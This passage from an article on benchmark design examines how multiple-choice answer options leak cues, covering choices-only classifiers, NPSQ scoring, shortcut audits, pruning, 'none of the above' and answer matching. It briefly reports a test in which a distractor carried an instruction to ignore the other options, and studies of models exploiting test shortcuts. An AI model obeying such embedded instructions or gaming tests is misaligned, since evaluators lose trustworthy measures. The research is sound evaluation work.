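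*SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026) uses both prompted and fine-tuned models to screen questions about surgical videos, because prompted models alone underestimate what a test-taker could exploit. Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier on options, and it scored 57.8% on one of their six datasets, where chance is 20%. However, the classifier also received the dataset's name and facts computed from the options, so it had more information than a test-taker who sees only the options.

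### Why one classifier gives only a lower bound

*Separability* is how well the best possible test-taker could tell the key from the distractors without the stem. It has an exact definition for two-option items. Let *D*₁ be the distribution of option pairs with the key in first place, and *D*₂ the distribution with the key in second place. The *total variation distance* between them is

TV = ½ Σ |*D*₁(*x*) − *D*₂(*x*)|,

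where the sum runs over all possible pairs *x*. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

When the key is equally likely to be in either position, the best accuracy any classifier can achieve is ½ + ½TV. A classifier with accuracy *A* therefore gives a lower bound on TV of 2*A* − 1, which is also its chance-corrected accuracy. For the two-option TruthfulQA, an accuracy of 83% means that TV is at least about 0.66, apart from sampling error. A more accurate classifier could raise this bound.

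A low score doesn't prove that a set is free of cues. Chandak and colleagues repeated their experiment with DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model. It scored about as well as Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and MMLU. On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which have up to ten options, it failed to learn and scored no better than always choosing the same position. An evaluator who had tried only DeBERTa would have missed the cues in both.

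Chandak and colleagues also describe their scores as lower bounds on the share of items a model can solve without the question. The corrected figures work better as lower bounds, because a classifier scores 25% by chance on a four-option set with no cues.

### When training and test items share options

The lower bound holds only if the classifier has learned something that applies to new items. A random split of one question set can break this condition, because the same options may appear in both halves. In the birthplace test, for example, the classifier would learn to pick Paris, though a model that never sees the answers might not pick it.

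Sharing can distort the result even when the counts are balanced. Suppose software writes 1,000 items, each with a different key, and takes each item's three distractors from the keys of other items. Every value is then a distractor three times, on average, for the one time it is the key, which satisfies the neutral condition. After a random split, about half of the distractors in the test items were keys in the training items. The key of a test item never was. A classifier that avoids former keys and guesses among the remaining options will score, on average,

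(1 − (1 − ½)⁴) / (4 × ½) ≈ 47%.

A classifier that favors options that were correct answers in the training set will score about 3%. This score comes from how the questions were split into training and test sets, not from the wording of the options. A model that takes the test one question at a time, without seeing the correct answers, cannot use this pattern.

Chandak and colleagues split some test sets at random, so shared options may have affected some of their scores. Brown and colleagues measured the size of this effect by keeping all the questions about one scene in the same part of the split. On VSI-Bench, this lowered the score of a classifier built on hand-picked features from 43.0% to 38.8%. The language model's gain from training fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it had learned was not specific to a scene. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting results from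 both kinds of split.

Mantha saw a larger difference in a model that does read the questions. Improvements to the method raised one version's accuracy by 18.6 points on the validation questions but only 9.4 points on the separate test set. The validation questions come from the same collection as the training questions and share many answers with them. Shared answers probably explain only part of the gap, because dental questions make up 29% of the test set but 5% of the training set.

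An evaluator who generates items can generate extra ones to train the classifier, using separate records and a separate pool of answers. The classifier can then learn only general patterns in the generator's output, such as long correct answers. Brown and colleagues point out that separate training data can miss patterns peculiar to the test set. It is therefore worth also splitting the test set, keeping related items together, and training the classifier on one part and testing it on the other.

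### Normalized Probability Shift by the Question

All these tests measure a question set. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, instead change how an evaluator scores each model. Their method, Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ), compares the probability that a model gives to an option with and without the stem. For an option *x*, a stem *Q* and the list of options *C*, the score is

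NPSQ = (log *P*(*x* | *Q*, *C*) − log *P*(*x* | *C*)) / (−log *P*(*x* | *C*)).

Each option's score is how much the stem raises its log-probability, divided by the largest possible rise, so the score cannot exceed 1. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. If the stem changes nothing, every option scores 0, so a preference that comes from the options alone cannot decide the answer.

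The numerator resembles an older score described in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). That score is an answer's log-probability after the question minus its log-probability after an empty or placeholder prompt.

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 50% without the stem and 60% with it, while option B rises from 10% to 30%. Ordinary scoring selects A, the more probable option given the stem. NPSQ selects B, whose probability tripled, with a score of 0.48 compared with 0.26 for A.

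Cho and colleagues also measured how often the options affect a model's choice more than the question does. For each item, they took the gap between the scores of the model's two highest-ranked options and split it into the part present without the stem and the part the stem adds. They call a decision *choice-sensitive* if the first part is larger, as it is in the example. They tested models on HellaSwag, MMLU and a set of school science questions. About 20% to 40% of decisions were choice-sensitive when the prompt listed all the options, compared with 50% to 60% when the software scored each option separately as a continuation of the question.

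Another test replaced one distractor in each item with irrelevant text. When "Hello, everyone." was one of the endings of a HellaSwag item, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) chose it 93% of the time under ordinary scoring, because a short, common phrase is more probable than a long, specific one. Under NPSQ, the model chose it less than 0.2% of the time.

The advantage was smaller when the prompt listed the options. One replacement option included an instruction to ignore the other options and named the best answer. On MMLU, Llama switched to this replacement in 27% of items with ordinary scoring and 10% with NPSQ. The accuracy of Mistral, another open model, fell notably in this kind of test even with NPSQ.

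These experiments show that NPSQ resists absurd options, but not that it measures knowledge more accurately. NPSQ changed some of the rankings between models, but Cho and colleagues had no independent measure of understanding to show which ranking was right. NPSQ also removes the influence of the options when they help a model, not just when they mislead it. When Llama answered MMLU questions by letter, 68% of its answers were correct, and 14 of those percentage points came from choice-sensitive decisions. NPSQ gave slightly lower accuracy than ordinary scoring when the prompt listed the options, and higher accuracy when the software scored them separately.

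NPSQ can also overcorrect. Suppose the options alone make a model 99% sure of the key, and adding the stem lowers this to 98%. The key's NPSQ is then about −1.0, while a distractor that rises from 0.1% to 0.2% scores 0.10 and becomes the model's answer. This happens because the denominator is close to zero when the options alone make a model almost certain, which is most likely in items with strong cues. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities and is awkward to apply to models that write out their reasoning before answering.

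## What answering without the question does and does not show

When GPT-5 was shown only the answer options for 1,000 school science questions, it picked the right one 56% of the time, more than twice the chance level. Researchers agree that models can beat chance this way but disagree about whether it means the test is flawed.

Some writers treat answering without the question as a defect. The blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, calls unintended strategies that raise a score without progress on the ability under test "shortcuts", and gives multiple-choice tests as an example. Chandak and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their trained classifier.

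*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, the source of the GPT-5 result, argues that success without the question is not always a flaw. A model may infer the question from the options and then answer it using the knowledge being tested. Suppose the options are coal, oil, natural gas and wind. The question probably asks which one is renewable, and a model has to know something about energy to see that. Students with partial knowledge make informed guesses in a similar way.

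### Memory, comparison and guessing the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Balepur and colleagues tested four open models on ARC (a set of school science questions), MMLU and HellaSwag. Given only the answer options, the models beat a program that always chose the letter that was most often correct in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 points. They then tested three explanations for this result.

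One possible explanation was that the models had memorised the answers. To test this, the researchers showed each question with the correct answer repeated as all four options, with four blank options, or with no options, and asked for the letter of the answer. A model could do well only by having memorised the letter. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. They are therefore unlikely to have memorised the letters, but a model could still recall the question from a familiar list of options.

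Another explanation was that some options look right on their own. To test this, the researchers had the models judge each option separately as true or false. If a model accepted *n* options including the key, it earned 1/*n* of a mark, the chance of picking the key from among them at random. It earned nothing if it accepted only distractors, and a quarter of a mark if it rejected everything. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so some of their success came from comparing the options.

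Finally, the researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as answering from the options directly. Replacing the invented question with an unrelated one from the same test lowered scores in 11 of 12 cases, so the invented questions contained useful information.

Balepur and colleagues read 100 of the questions that Llama 2 invented for ARC, half from items it got right and half from items it got wrong. Of the 50 questions from correct answers, 43 could be answered by one of the options, and 18 of those 43 (42%) had the same meaning as the original. None of the questions from wrong answers did. When a question made sense but differed from the original, a person answering it with the help of Google scored 29%, little better than random guessing.

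Llama had therefore recovered the real question in about a third of its successes. Some of the others must have been lucky guesses, and the researchers suggest that cues in the options may explain the rest.

### Strategies in reasoning traces

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this *reasoning trace* may show how they choose. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, covers 12 models and 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test when the models saw the question, and in 15 when they saw only the options. Longer reasoning only slightly raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy with the options alone.

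One researcher read 180 traces for ARC items, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model, and sorted their contents into five strategies:

| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | One option says that something needs energy to survive, which is true |
| Ruling out false options | An option has rabbits eating mice, but rabbits eat plants |
| Noticing patterns | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
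| Guessing the question | The question must ask how to make results reliable |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number on the list |

According to the paper, only the last of these is a way around the test. Among ARC traces that included a guess at the question, the guess matched the real question in 83% of successes and 9% of failures. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

The paper's statistical analysis found no reliable link between guessing the missing question and answering correctly on either test. On ARC, traces that used shallow cues were more likely to end in a wrong answer, while on MMLU no strategy reliably predicted success or failure.

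A reasoning trace may not describe what led the model to its answer, so *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* reports three checks. When models reasoned, they kept the answer they had given without reasoning far more often than expected by chance. GPT-5 could identify the model's chosen option from a trace more than 90% of the time. The researchers also altered 42 items, for example by listing the correct option twice or replacing an option with "banana", and the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer.

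These checks support the paper's description of traces as "soft evidence", but they leave room for doubt. A justification that a model makes up after choosing would also point clearly to the chosen option. Duplicated options and stray bananas are much easier to notice than slight differences in length or tone, which could sway a model without appearing in its trace.

A model may also sometimes recall a question that it appears to infer. *BenchMarker* reports that 39% of the ARC items and 45% of the MMLU items it sampled are online. None of the guessed questions matched the original word for word, but a model could paraphrase a question it had memorized. New, unpublished items would better test whether models can infer the question.

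### How BenchMarker counts shortcuts

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of success automatically. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) see an item's options, reason step by step, choose an answer and then guess the question. A judge compares each guess with the real question. The method flags the item as having a shortcut if at least two of the three models choose the correct answer but guess a different question.

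In one item, the question is what belongs in a recycling bin, and the options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. If a model chooses the soda can and guesses that the question was "Which can you drink?", the item counts as having a shortcut, but if it guesses that the question was about recycling, the item passes.

On TruthfulQA, choices-only accuracy was 83%, but only 6% of items counted as having a shortcut under this rule. Across the 12 benchmarks, that share ranged from 4% to 23%. Balepur and colleagues conclude that choices-only accuracy alone overstates the problem.

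A person checked the judge's decisions on 271 items. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with the person 82% of the time, while a judge that never reported a shortcut would have agreed 64% of the time. But both the person and the judge were deciding only whether two questions had the same meaning. The check therefore shows that the judge can compare questions fairly well, but not that the items it flags contain cues or that the others don't.

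Random guessing can also cause an item to be flagged as having a shortcut. If three models guess at random on a three-option item, at least two will choose the key about 26% of the time (7 in 27). With four options, the figure is about 16%. If the models also guess the wrong question, the item is flagged. The highest rate in the audit, 23%, was for Social IQa, which has three options per item. Social IQa does contain cues, since BERT-large learned to beat chance from its options alone, but the 23% rate doesn't prove it.

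A model may instead answer some flagged items from knowledge. If the options are four statements about what animals eat and only one is true, a model that knows about animals can choose the true one. The software will still flag the item if the model guesses the wrong question.

### When a cue and a correct guess go together

A more serious problem is that a model can use a cue to pick the answer and still guess the question. Someone who knows that "used soda can" is the answer and sees the other three options could probably work out that the question is about recycling. A model that picks the can because it is the only drink could do the same. Since *BenchMarker* asks for the question after the answer, the model may be guessing a question to explain a choice it has already made.

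The 83% and 9% on ARC have the same weakness. Models may choose the correct option because they guess the right question, or they may guess the right question because they have already found that option some other way. The figures alone can't show which came first.

Sometimes a model spots the odd option and infers the missing question in the same step. In the example with coal, oil, natural gas and wind, noticing that wind is the odd one out is also how a model works out that the question is about renewable energy. The model uses real knowledge, but the item is still easier than its writer probably intended, because the options suggest both the question and the answer.

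This matters particularly for TruthfulQA, where many options repeat words from the question. If several options mention swallowing watermelon seeds, a model can infer the question without knowing what happens to the seeds. It can then choose the answer using another cue, such as a negative opening or a difference from the other options. *BenchMarker*'s 6% is therefore the share of items that models solved without inferring the question. The success of Turner and Kurzeja's two rules suggests that the share with usable cues could be much higher.

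Changing the suspected cue gives better evidence of how a model chose its answer than asking it to explain itself. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* tests this on an item asking which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the options, correctly chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle. The stove hints at least as strongly that the question is about heat, so the model probably got the original item right by picking the odd one out. This is only one item, but an evaluator could repeat the procedure on a larger sample.

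The source of the items also affects which explanation is more likely. A model given only the options Paris, Warsaw, Ulm and Breslau may guess that the question asks where a scientist was born, but the options don't identify the scientist. If it assumes that the question is about Marie Curie because Warsaw is an option, it is relying on her fame. High choices-only accuracy is therefore stronger evidence of cues for items generated from records, or from private documents outside the model's training data, than for general science questions.

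### What cues do to ordinary scores

A model that can find the key without the question may know the answer anyway when it sees the question, and then the cue adds nothing to its score. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *x* of the items, and cues reveal the key in a share *c* of them, spread evenly over what it knows and doesn't know. If it guesses at random on the rest, the cues raise its score by

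*c*(1 − *x*)(1 − 1/*k*).

With four options and cues in 20% of items, a model that knows 90% of the answers gains 1.5 points, while one that knows 40% gains 9. The cues narrow the gap between them from 37.5 to 30 points but don't change their order. The order can change only when models are close and differ in how well they use cues. A model that knows 78% of the answers and uses every cue would score 86.8%, compared with 85% for one that knows 80% and uses none.

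*BenchMarker*'s results fit this pattern. Balepur and colleagues ranked ten models on all the items and again after removing those with shortcuts. The order did not change, even between GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which were only 0.4 points apart. When they removed badly written items instead, models moved by up to two places. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took first.

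On these tests, bad writing seems to affect rankings more than shortcuts do. But the unchanged order would also make sense if many items were flagged for shortcuts because of lucky guesses, since removing items at random rarely changes a ranking. The models' accuracy also suggests lucky guesses. Models should do better on items that give away their answers, but averaged across the 12 benchmarks they scored 73% on the flagged items and 77% on the others. On TruthfulQA they scored 60% and 78%, though the 60% comes from only about 25 items.

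Balepur and colleagues also removed every item that models could solve from the options alone, whatever question they guessed. This lowered ordinary scores, as an earlier study had found. The removed items may have been easier because of cues, or because they tested common knowledge that also made the question easy to guess.

Comparing a model's scores with and without the question gives a rough indication of how much the options help it. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored nearly as well without the question as with it when they answered immediately. The gap widened noticeably when they reasoned first. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* therefore recommends testing reasoning models with and without the question. If the two scores are close, the score with the question is weak evidence that the model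 can answer the questions.

### Seeing the options before reasoning

Options can also raise scores even when they contain no cues. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks in several formats. In one format, the model sees the question and the options, reasons, and then chooses. In another, it sees only the question and has to produce the answer.

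Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Some of that gain comes from guessing, so Raman and colleagues subtract the score a model would get if it guessed at random on every question it couldn't answer without options. If *A*₁ is its accuracy with options and *A*₂ its accuracy without them, the remaining gain is

*E* = (*A*₁ − 1/*k*) − *A*₂(*k* − 1)/*k*.

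For example, a model that scores 60% without options would score 70% on a four-option test by guessing on the rest. If it actually scores 92%, then *E* is 22 points. Nearly every model in the study gained more from the options than guessing would explain. This extra gain was generally larger for reasoning models, though OpenAI's o3 had less room to improve because it already answered 77% correctly without options.

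This gain measures something different from choices-only accuracy, because the model has the question throughout. For example, a question might ask for the whole number *x* that satisfies *x*³ + *x* = 68, with the options 3, 4, 5 and 6. A model can't infer the answer from the options alone, but if it also has the question, it can try each number until it finds that 4³ + 4 = 68. It can also notice a mistake when its own answer isn't on the list, and better-matched distractors wouldn't prevent either strategy.

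In the same study, models chose answers from the options alone. The best, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, scored 13 points above chance. This is much less than the gain from seeing the options with the question, although the two figures cover different sets of items.

A model could also work out its own answer and pick the closest option, but this happened in only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them. To look for other effects, Raman and colleagues had models reason about the question alone and then choose an option immediately. They used non-reasoning models and Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off for the final choice. All but one of these models did better when they could see the options while reasoning, even after the researchers subtracted the models' choices-only success. This correction probably understates the benefit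 of seeing the options, because it also subtracts success on items that the models could have answered anyway.

The gap may differ in size for other subjects, though. To grade written answers automatically, the researchers kept only questions whose answers a program could check, such as numbers and formulas. These are also the questions where trying each option works best. Strict grading may also widen the gap, since it counts a correct answer in an unexpected form as wrong.

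Raman and colleagues also compared choices-only scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro after correcting for the number of options. Most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro, unlike the trained classifier of Chandak and colleagues, but reasoning models still scored higher on MMLU-Pro than other models did on MMLU. The newest models in any of these studies date from 2025. More capable models have generally scored higher without the question, so current models may score higher still.

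The 2026 ICML version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model chooses often does not reflect the mistake it made. This weakens one argument for building distractors from common errors. In the earlier problem about a baker's rolls, a model that chooses 48 may have forgotten to subtract the rolls already sold, or it may have calculated 45 and chosen the nearest option.

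## Removing the cues, or withholding the options

An evaluator who finds cues in a question set can delete the worst items, rewrite them, or stop showing models the options. Deleting items (pruning) takes the least work because the remaining items need no new fact-checking. But it makes the test smaller and targets only the cues that a classifier or a model has found.

### Audit-Prune

Namjoo and colleagues turned their audit of six surface features into a pruning algorithm called Audit-Prune. They designed it for questions with one correct and one incorrect answer, and applied it to the 790 pairs in the two-option TruthfulQA. The AUC of the audit's classifier, which measures how well it separates correct from incorrect answers, starts at 0.715, where chance is 0.5. The evaluator picks a threshold, such as 0.53, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

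1. Fit the classifier to all the pairs, which gives each feature *j* a weight βⱼ.
2. Score each pair by how much it contributes to the cues.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score.
4. Refit the classifier to the remaining pairs, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the AUC is at or below the threshold.
5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUC above the threshold.

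The score of pair *i* is

*b*ᵢ = Σ |βⱼ| |Δᵢⱼ|,

where Δᵢⱼ is the difference between the pair's correct and incorrect answers on feature *j*, in standard deviations. The sum includes a feature only if the pair differs in the same direction as the set does on average.

Suppose a question asks what happens if you break a mirror, and the answers are "nothing happens" (correct) and "you get seven years of bad luck". Correct answers in TruthfulQA contain more negations on average, so this pair fits the pattern. If the weight for negations is 0.8 and one extra negation equals 1.5 standard deviations, the feature adds 1.2 to the pair's score. The feature adds nothing to the score of a pair whose incorrect answer has the extra negation. The algorithm tends to keep such pairs, which help balance the ones that fit the pattern.

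With a threshold of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored. The AUC fell to 0.528, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 52.2%. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and removed them in that order, instead of refitting after every removal, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

The algorithm doesn't always find the largest possible subset. Another way of scoring the pairs kept 559 at a threshold of 0.55, compared with 492 for the standard score, but only 386 at 0.53. The final AUC is also less impressive than it looks, because the algorithm chose the pairs to lower it. It shows that the six features now reveal little, but testing more features or using a trained language model might still reveal cues.

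Fourteen open models ranked in nearly the same order on the 476 pairs as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.915. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them scored below 0.915, so pruning disturbed the ranking slightly more than random removal usually does. The high correlation is only modestly reassuring, because many of the models are easy to tell apart (they range from the GPT-2 era to Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters) and the full set includes every item in the pruned one. Some models may also have gained more from the cues than others, in which case removing the cues should change the ranking.

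Pruning also changed what the test covers. It kept 78 of the 100 pairs on general misconceptions and all 11 on facts that depend on the speaker's location, but only six of 22 on superstitions, three of 16 on nutrition and one of ten on politics. Correct answers about superstitions are so often negative that the topic and the cue are hard to separate. Scores on the smaller set are also less precise, with the standard error for a model that scores 70% rising from 1.6 to 2.1 percentage points.

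An evaluator who generates questions can make extra ones before pruning and set a minimum number for each topic. But if most items on a topic share a cue, new items from the same generator will have it too, so it is better to change the template or the prompt.

### Other ways to choose what to delete

AFLite, an older pruning algorithm, uses embeddings instead of a list of named features. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced it with WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, and Ronan Le Bras and colleagues later generalised it. The algorithm deletes whole items, whereas the adversarial filtering behind HellaSwag replaces easy distractors. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random halves of the set and tests each one on the other half. It then discards the items they most often get right and repeats the process on the rest.

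Namjoo and colleagues ran a version of AFLite on TruthfulQA, with 64 classifiers per round, and removed the ten most predictable pairs each time. With 476 pairs left, their audit gave an AUC of 0.603, compared with 0.528 for Audit-Prune and 0.715 for random removal. This comparison favours Audit-Prune, because the audit uses the same six features that Audit-Prune used to select its pairs. AFLite may have removed other cues that the audit can't detect. But AFLite's embeddings capture meaning as well as style, so it may delete a sound item because its false answer is obviously false.

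Selecting items for other reasons doesn't remove cues. One published short version of TruthfulQA uses questions chosen to predict scores on the full set. Its 95 usable pairs have an AUC of 0.702, almost the same as the full set's.

Another approach is to delete the items that language models can answer from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this with the biology questions in WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The study removed dangerous material from training data and used the test to check whether the resulting models lacked the knowledge. Cues in the options make this check less reliable because they can let a model that knows no biology score well above the 25% expected from guessing.

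Three models saw the options of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio items without the questions, and all three chose the correct answer for 405 of them (32%). The researchers deleted these items and called the other 868 WMDP-Bio Robust. Two of the models scored 51.4% and 50.1% without the questions. If each of the three had been right about half the time, independently, they would all have been right on about 13% of the items, so they probably responded to many of the same cues or drew on the same knowledge.

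On the 868 remaining items, those two models' answers score 28.7% and 26.8%, close to chance. But the filter deleted only items that these models had answered correctly, which necessarily lowered their scores, so the low scores don't show that the cues are gone. A stronger model might still find cues that all three missed. Namjoo and colleagues cite a 2026 study of legal questions by Volodymyr Ovcharov as a warning that filtering against one model may not protect a test from the next model.

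Some of the 405 items may have been sound, since a model that knows biology can sometimes infer the question from its options. Deleting such items could remove the better-known facts from the test and make a model appear to know less about dangerous biology than it does.

*ComparisonQA* (2024) filters a large set of generated questions by whether models answer them correctly and how uncertain the models are. Experts found shortcuts in about 9% of a sample of 200 questions, compared with 2.1% in the filtered set of 81,000. Uncertainty was better than correctness at selecting good questions without making the set much smaller. The paper describes the choice of settings as a trade-off between quality, difficulty and size.

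### Why GoldenSwag still contains cues

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) criticises HellaSwag for nonsensical text in its passages and keys. It also argues that an item doesn't test common sense if a model can pick the right ending without the passage, and prompted models had scored up to 70% that way. The researchers therefore selected a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag. Without the passage, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the classifier trained by Chandak and colleagues does better (93%, up from 87%).

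The two tests probably detect different cues. Deleting the items whose key simply sounds most sensible lowers a prompted model's score. But however many items are deleted, those left in GoldenSwag still have a human-written key and machine-written distractors. Removing items with badly written keys may even make the human and machine writing easier to tell apart. The six-point gap is only approximate, but a score of 93% leaves little doubt that strong cues remain.

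Cleaning a test can also introduce new faults. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues used their language-model judges to compare HellaSwag with GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of it. The share of items with options of unequal length fell from 52% to 43%, and far fewer items had several correct answers. But the share with a grammatical mismatch between stem and options rose from 68% to 79%, and the researchers suggest that automated filtering may be the cause.

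MMLU-Redux corrects wrong keys and ambiguous questions in MMLU. The average accuracy of ten models rose from 79% on the original to 81% on the revision, while the share of writing rules that items broke stayed at 12%. After repairing a test, an evaluator should rerun every check, including those for faults the repair did not target.

### Rewriting an option

Rewriting an item to remove a cue keeps the item in the test. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* gives an example in which a car engine appeared among kitchen objects, breaking the rule that options should be similar in content. Replacing the engine with a gas stove stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from finding the key without the question. The paper proposes reading models' reasoning to find such cues, then using educators' writing rules to fix them, but it tries this on only one item.

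The repaired item still has an odd one out, but it is now a distractor. Gemini chose the glass bottle and gave as its reason that the other options involve heating or preserving. This cue could mislead a model that also sees the question. If software repaired every item this way, the odd one out would always be wrong, and a test-taker could learn to avoid it. A more complete repair would also replace the bottle with another kitchen object that involves heating or cooling.

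When an item is generated from a record, the record determines the correct answer, so the software usually has to remove cues by changing the distractors. For example, if Paris stands out by its frequency among the options for Becquerel's birthplace, choosing different wrong cities is easier than rewriting anything. Namjoo and colleagues prefer pruning to rewriting because new text needs another check for truth. That extra check matters less for generated items, since the software has to check every distractor anyway.

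### "None of the above"

A model can answer a four-option question by ruling out three options, without knowing why the fourth is right. Replacing one option with "none of the above" makes elimination less reliable, because the correct answer may be the option that was removed.

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) applies this change to existing tests automatically. It deletes one option at random and adds "none of the above", which becomes the key if the deleted option was the key. With four options, "none of the above" is therefore correct in about a quarter of the altered items. Always choosing it scores no better than chance, which satisfies the neutral condition.

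Raman and colleagues use almost the same rule, but fix the proportion instead of leaving it to chance. They replace the key in exactly 1/*k* of the questions and a random distractor in the others. They word the replacement "No other option is correct" because they also shuffle the options.

Elhady and colleagues altered six tests and ran 18 open models on them. Average accuracy fell by about 12 points, with drops of 7 to 20 points for individual models. The change also widened the gap between models that had scored similarly. On the original tests, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 74.7% and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion scored 76.8%. On the altered versions, they scored 54.9% and 67.0%.

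The effect was smaller on MMLU and two revisions of it. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.6 points when models answered immediately and 5.2 when they reasoned first. Two models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost only 2.0 and 2.5 points when they reasoned, so the change may not make the questions much harder for current reasoning models.

The method doesn't work for questions that ask for the best of several acceptable answers. One MMLU-Pro question asks which definition best describes media convergence. If the software deletes the best definition, the next best becomes the right choice, so "none of the above" is wrong. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier that found such questions 98.9% of the time, and they left those questions unchanged. Such questions make up about 20% of MMLU and its revisions and less than 5% of the other three tests.

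Generated items have a similar weakness if a distractor is accidentally true. If "none of the above" replaces the marked answer, the true distractor becomes the only right choice, and the test penalises every model that picks it. An evaluator should check that every distractor is false before adding "none of the above".

It also leaves many cues in place. Suppose the key is always the longest of four options. A test-taker who doesn't know any of the answers but always picks the longest option will be right whenever the key is present, so the score falls from 100% to 75%, still three times the chance level. A test-taker who also chooses "none of the above" when no option is unusually long can score even higher.

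Models may also avoid "none of the above" for reasons unrelated to knowledge, as some students do even when it is correct. The rubric in *BenchMarker* advises against the option altogether. Raman and colleagues found that when a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose it, the model was right 85% of the time. But the model chose it in only 58% of the items where the key was missing, and chose a wrong answer in the other 42%. It therefore did not overuse the new option.

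### Answer matching

The surest way to prevent a model from using the options is to withhold them. In *answer matching*, the model under test sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second language model, the matcher, compares this answer with a reference answer, usually the correct option from the original question. For example, if the question is where Becquerel was born and the reference answer is "Paris", the matcher should accept "He was born in Paris, France".

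With a reference answer, the matcher has a much easier task than a model that must judge answers from its own knowledge. To show this, Chandak and colleagues tested several scoring methods on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. A program can reliably check written answers to these problems, so they used its verdicts as the ground truth and measured how well each method agreed with them, question by question, using Scott's π. Like Cohen's κ, π corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, but it calculates the agreement expected by chance as *m*² + (1 − *m*)², where *m* is the average of the shares of answers that the two methods mark as correct. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

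| Scoring method | Agreement with ground truth (π) |
|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek-V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Choosing the most probable option as a continuation | 0.07 |

A tiny matcher that had the reference answer did better than a model about 400 times its size that did not. When multiple-choice results disagreed with the ground truth, they usually overrated the model. In 85% of these cases, the model picked the correct option but could not write the correct answer.

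Part of the difference between 0.97 and 0.26 comes from how the comparison was made. The matcher and the ground truth grade the same written answer, while the multiple-choice result comes from a separate attempt at the question. A model that is right on one attempt and wrong on the other lowers π even if the options contain no cues. The figures are good evidence that small models can match mathematical answers, but they don't show how much of the error in multiple choice comes from cues.

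Most subjects have no program that can check written answers, so Chandak and colleagues also compared matchers with people. Four models answered questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Two of the researchers graded about 800 answers for each test by comparing them with the reference, often using web searches and calculators. They kept the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA questions that both considered specific enough to have one right answer.

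On these questions, the grades from Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters matched the human graders' nearly as well as the human graders' matched each other's, and larger matchers differed from the graders by an amount within the range of human disagreement. Results from multiple choice and from judges without a reference answer matched human grades much less closely. More than 80% of the errors made by the strongest judges without a reference came from accepting wrong answers.

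Without the options, models scored over 20 points lower on the GPQA questions, and the best of those tested in 2025 reached 60%. Small commercial models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up in the rankings, while several open models moved down. The rankings were nearly the same whichever of three models matched responses to the reference answers, and Chandak and colleagues saw no sign that these models favoured their own answers.

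Evaluating 17 models by answer matching cost about the same in total as multiple choice when DeepSeek-V3 was the matcher, and less with Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model. Most of the expense comes from generating the models' answers, which are longer when the models see options. A model often solves the problem first, finds that its answer isn't on the list, and then starts again or checks each option in turn.

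### Which questions work without options

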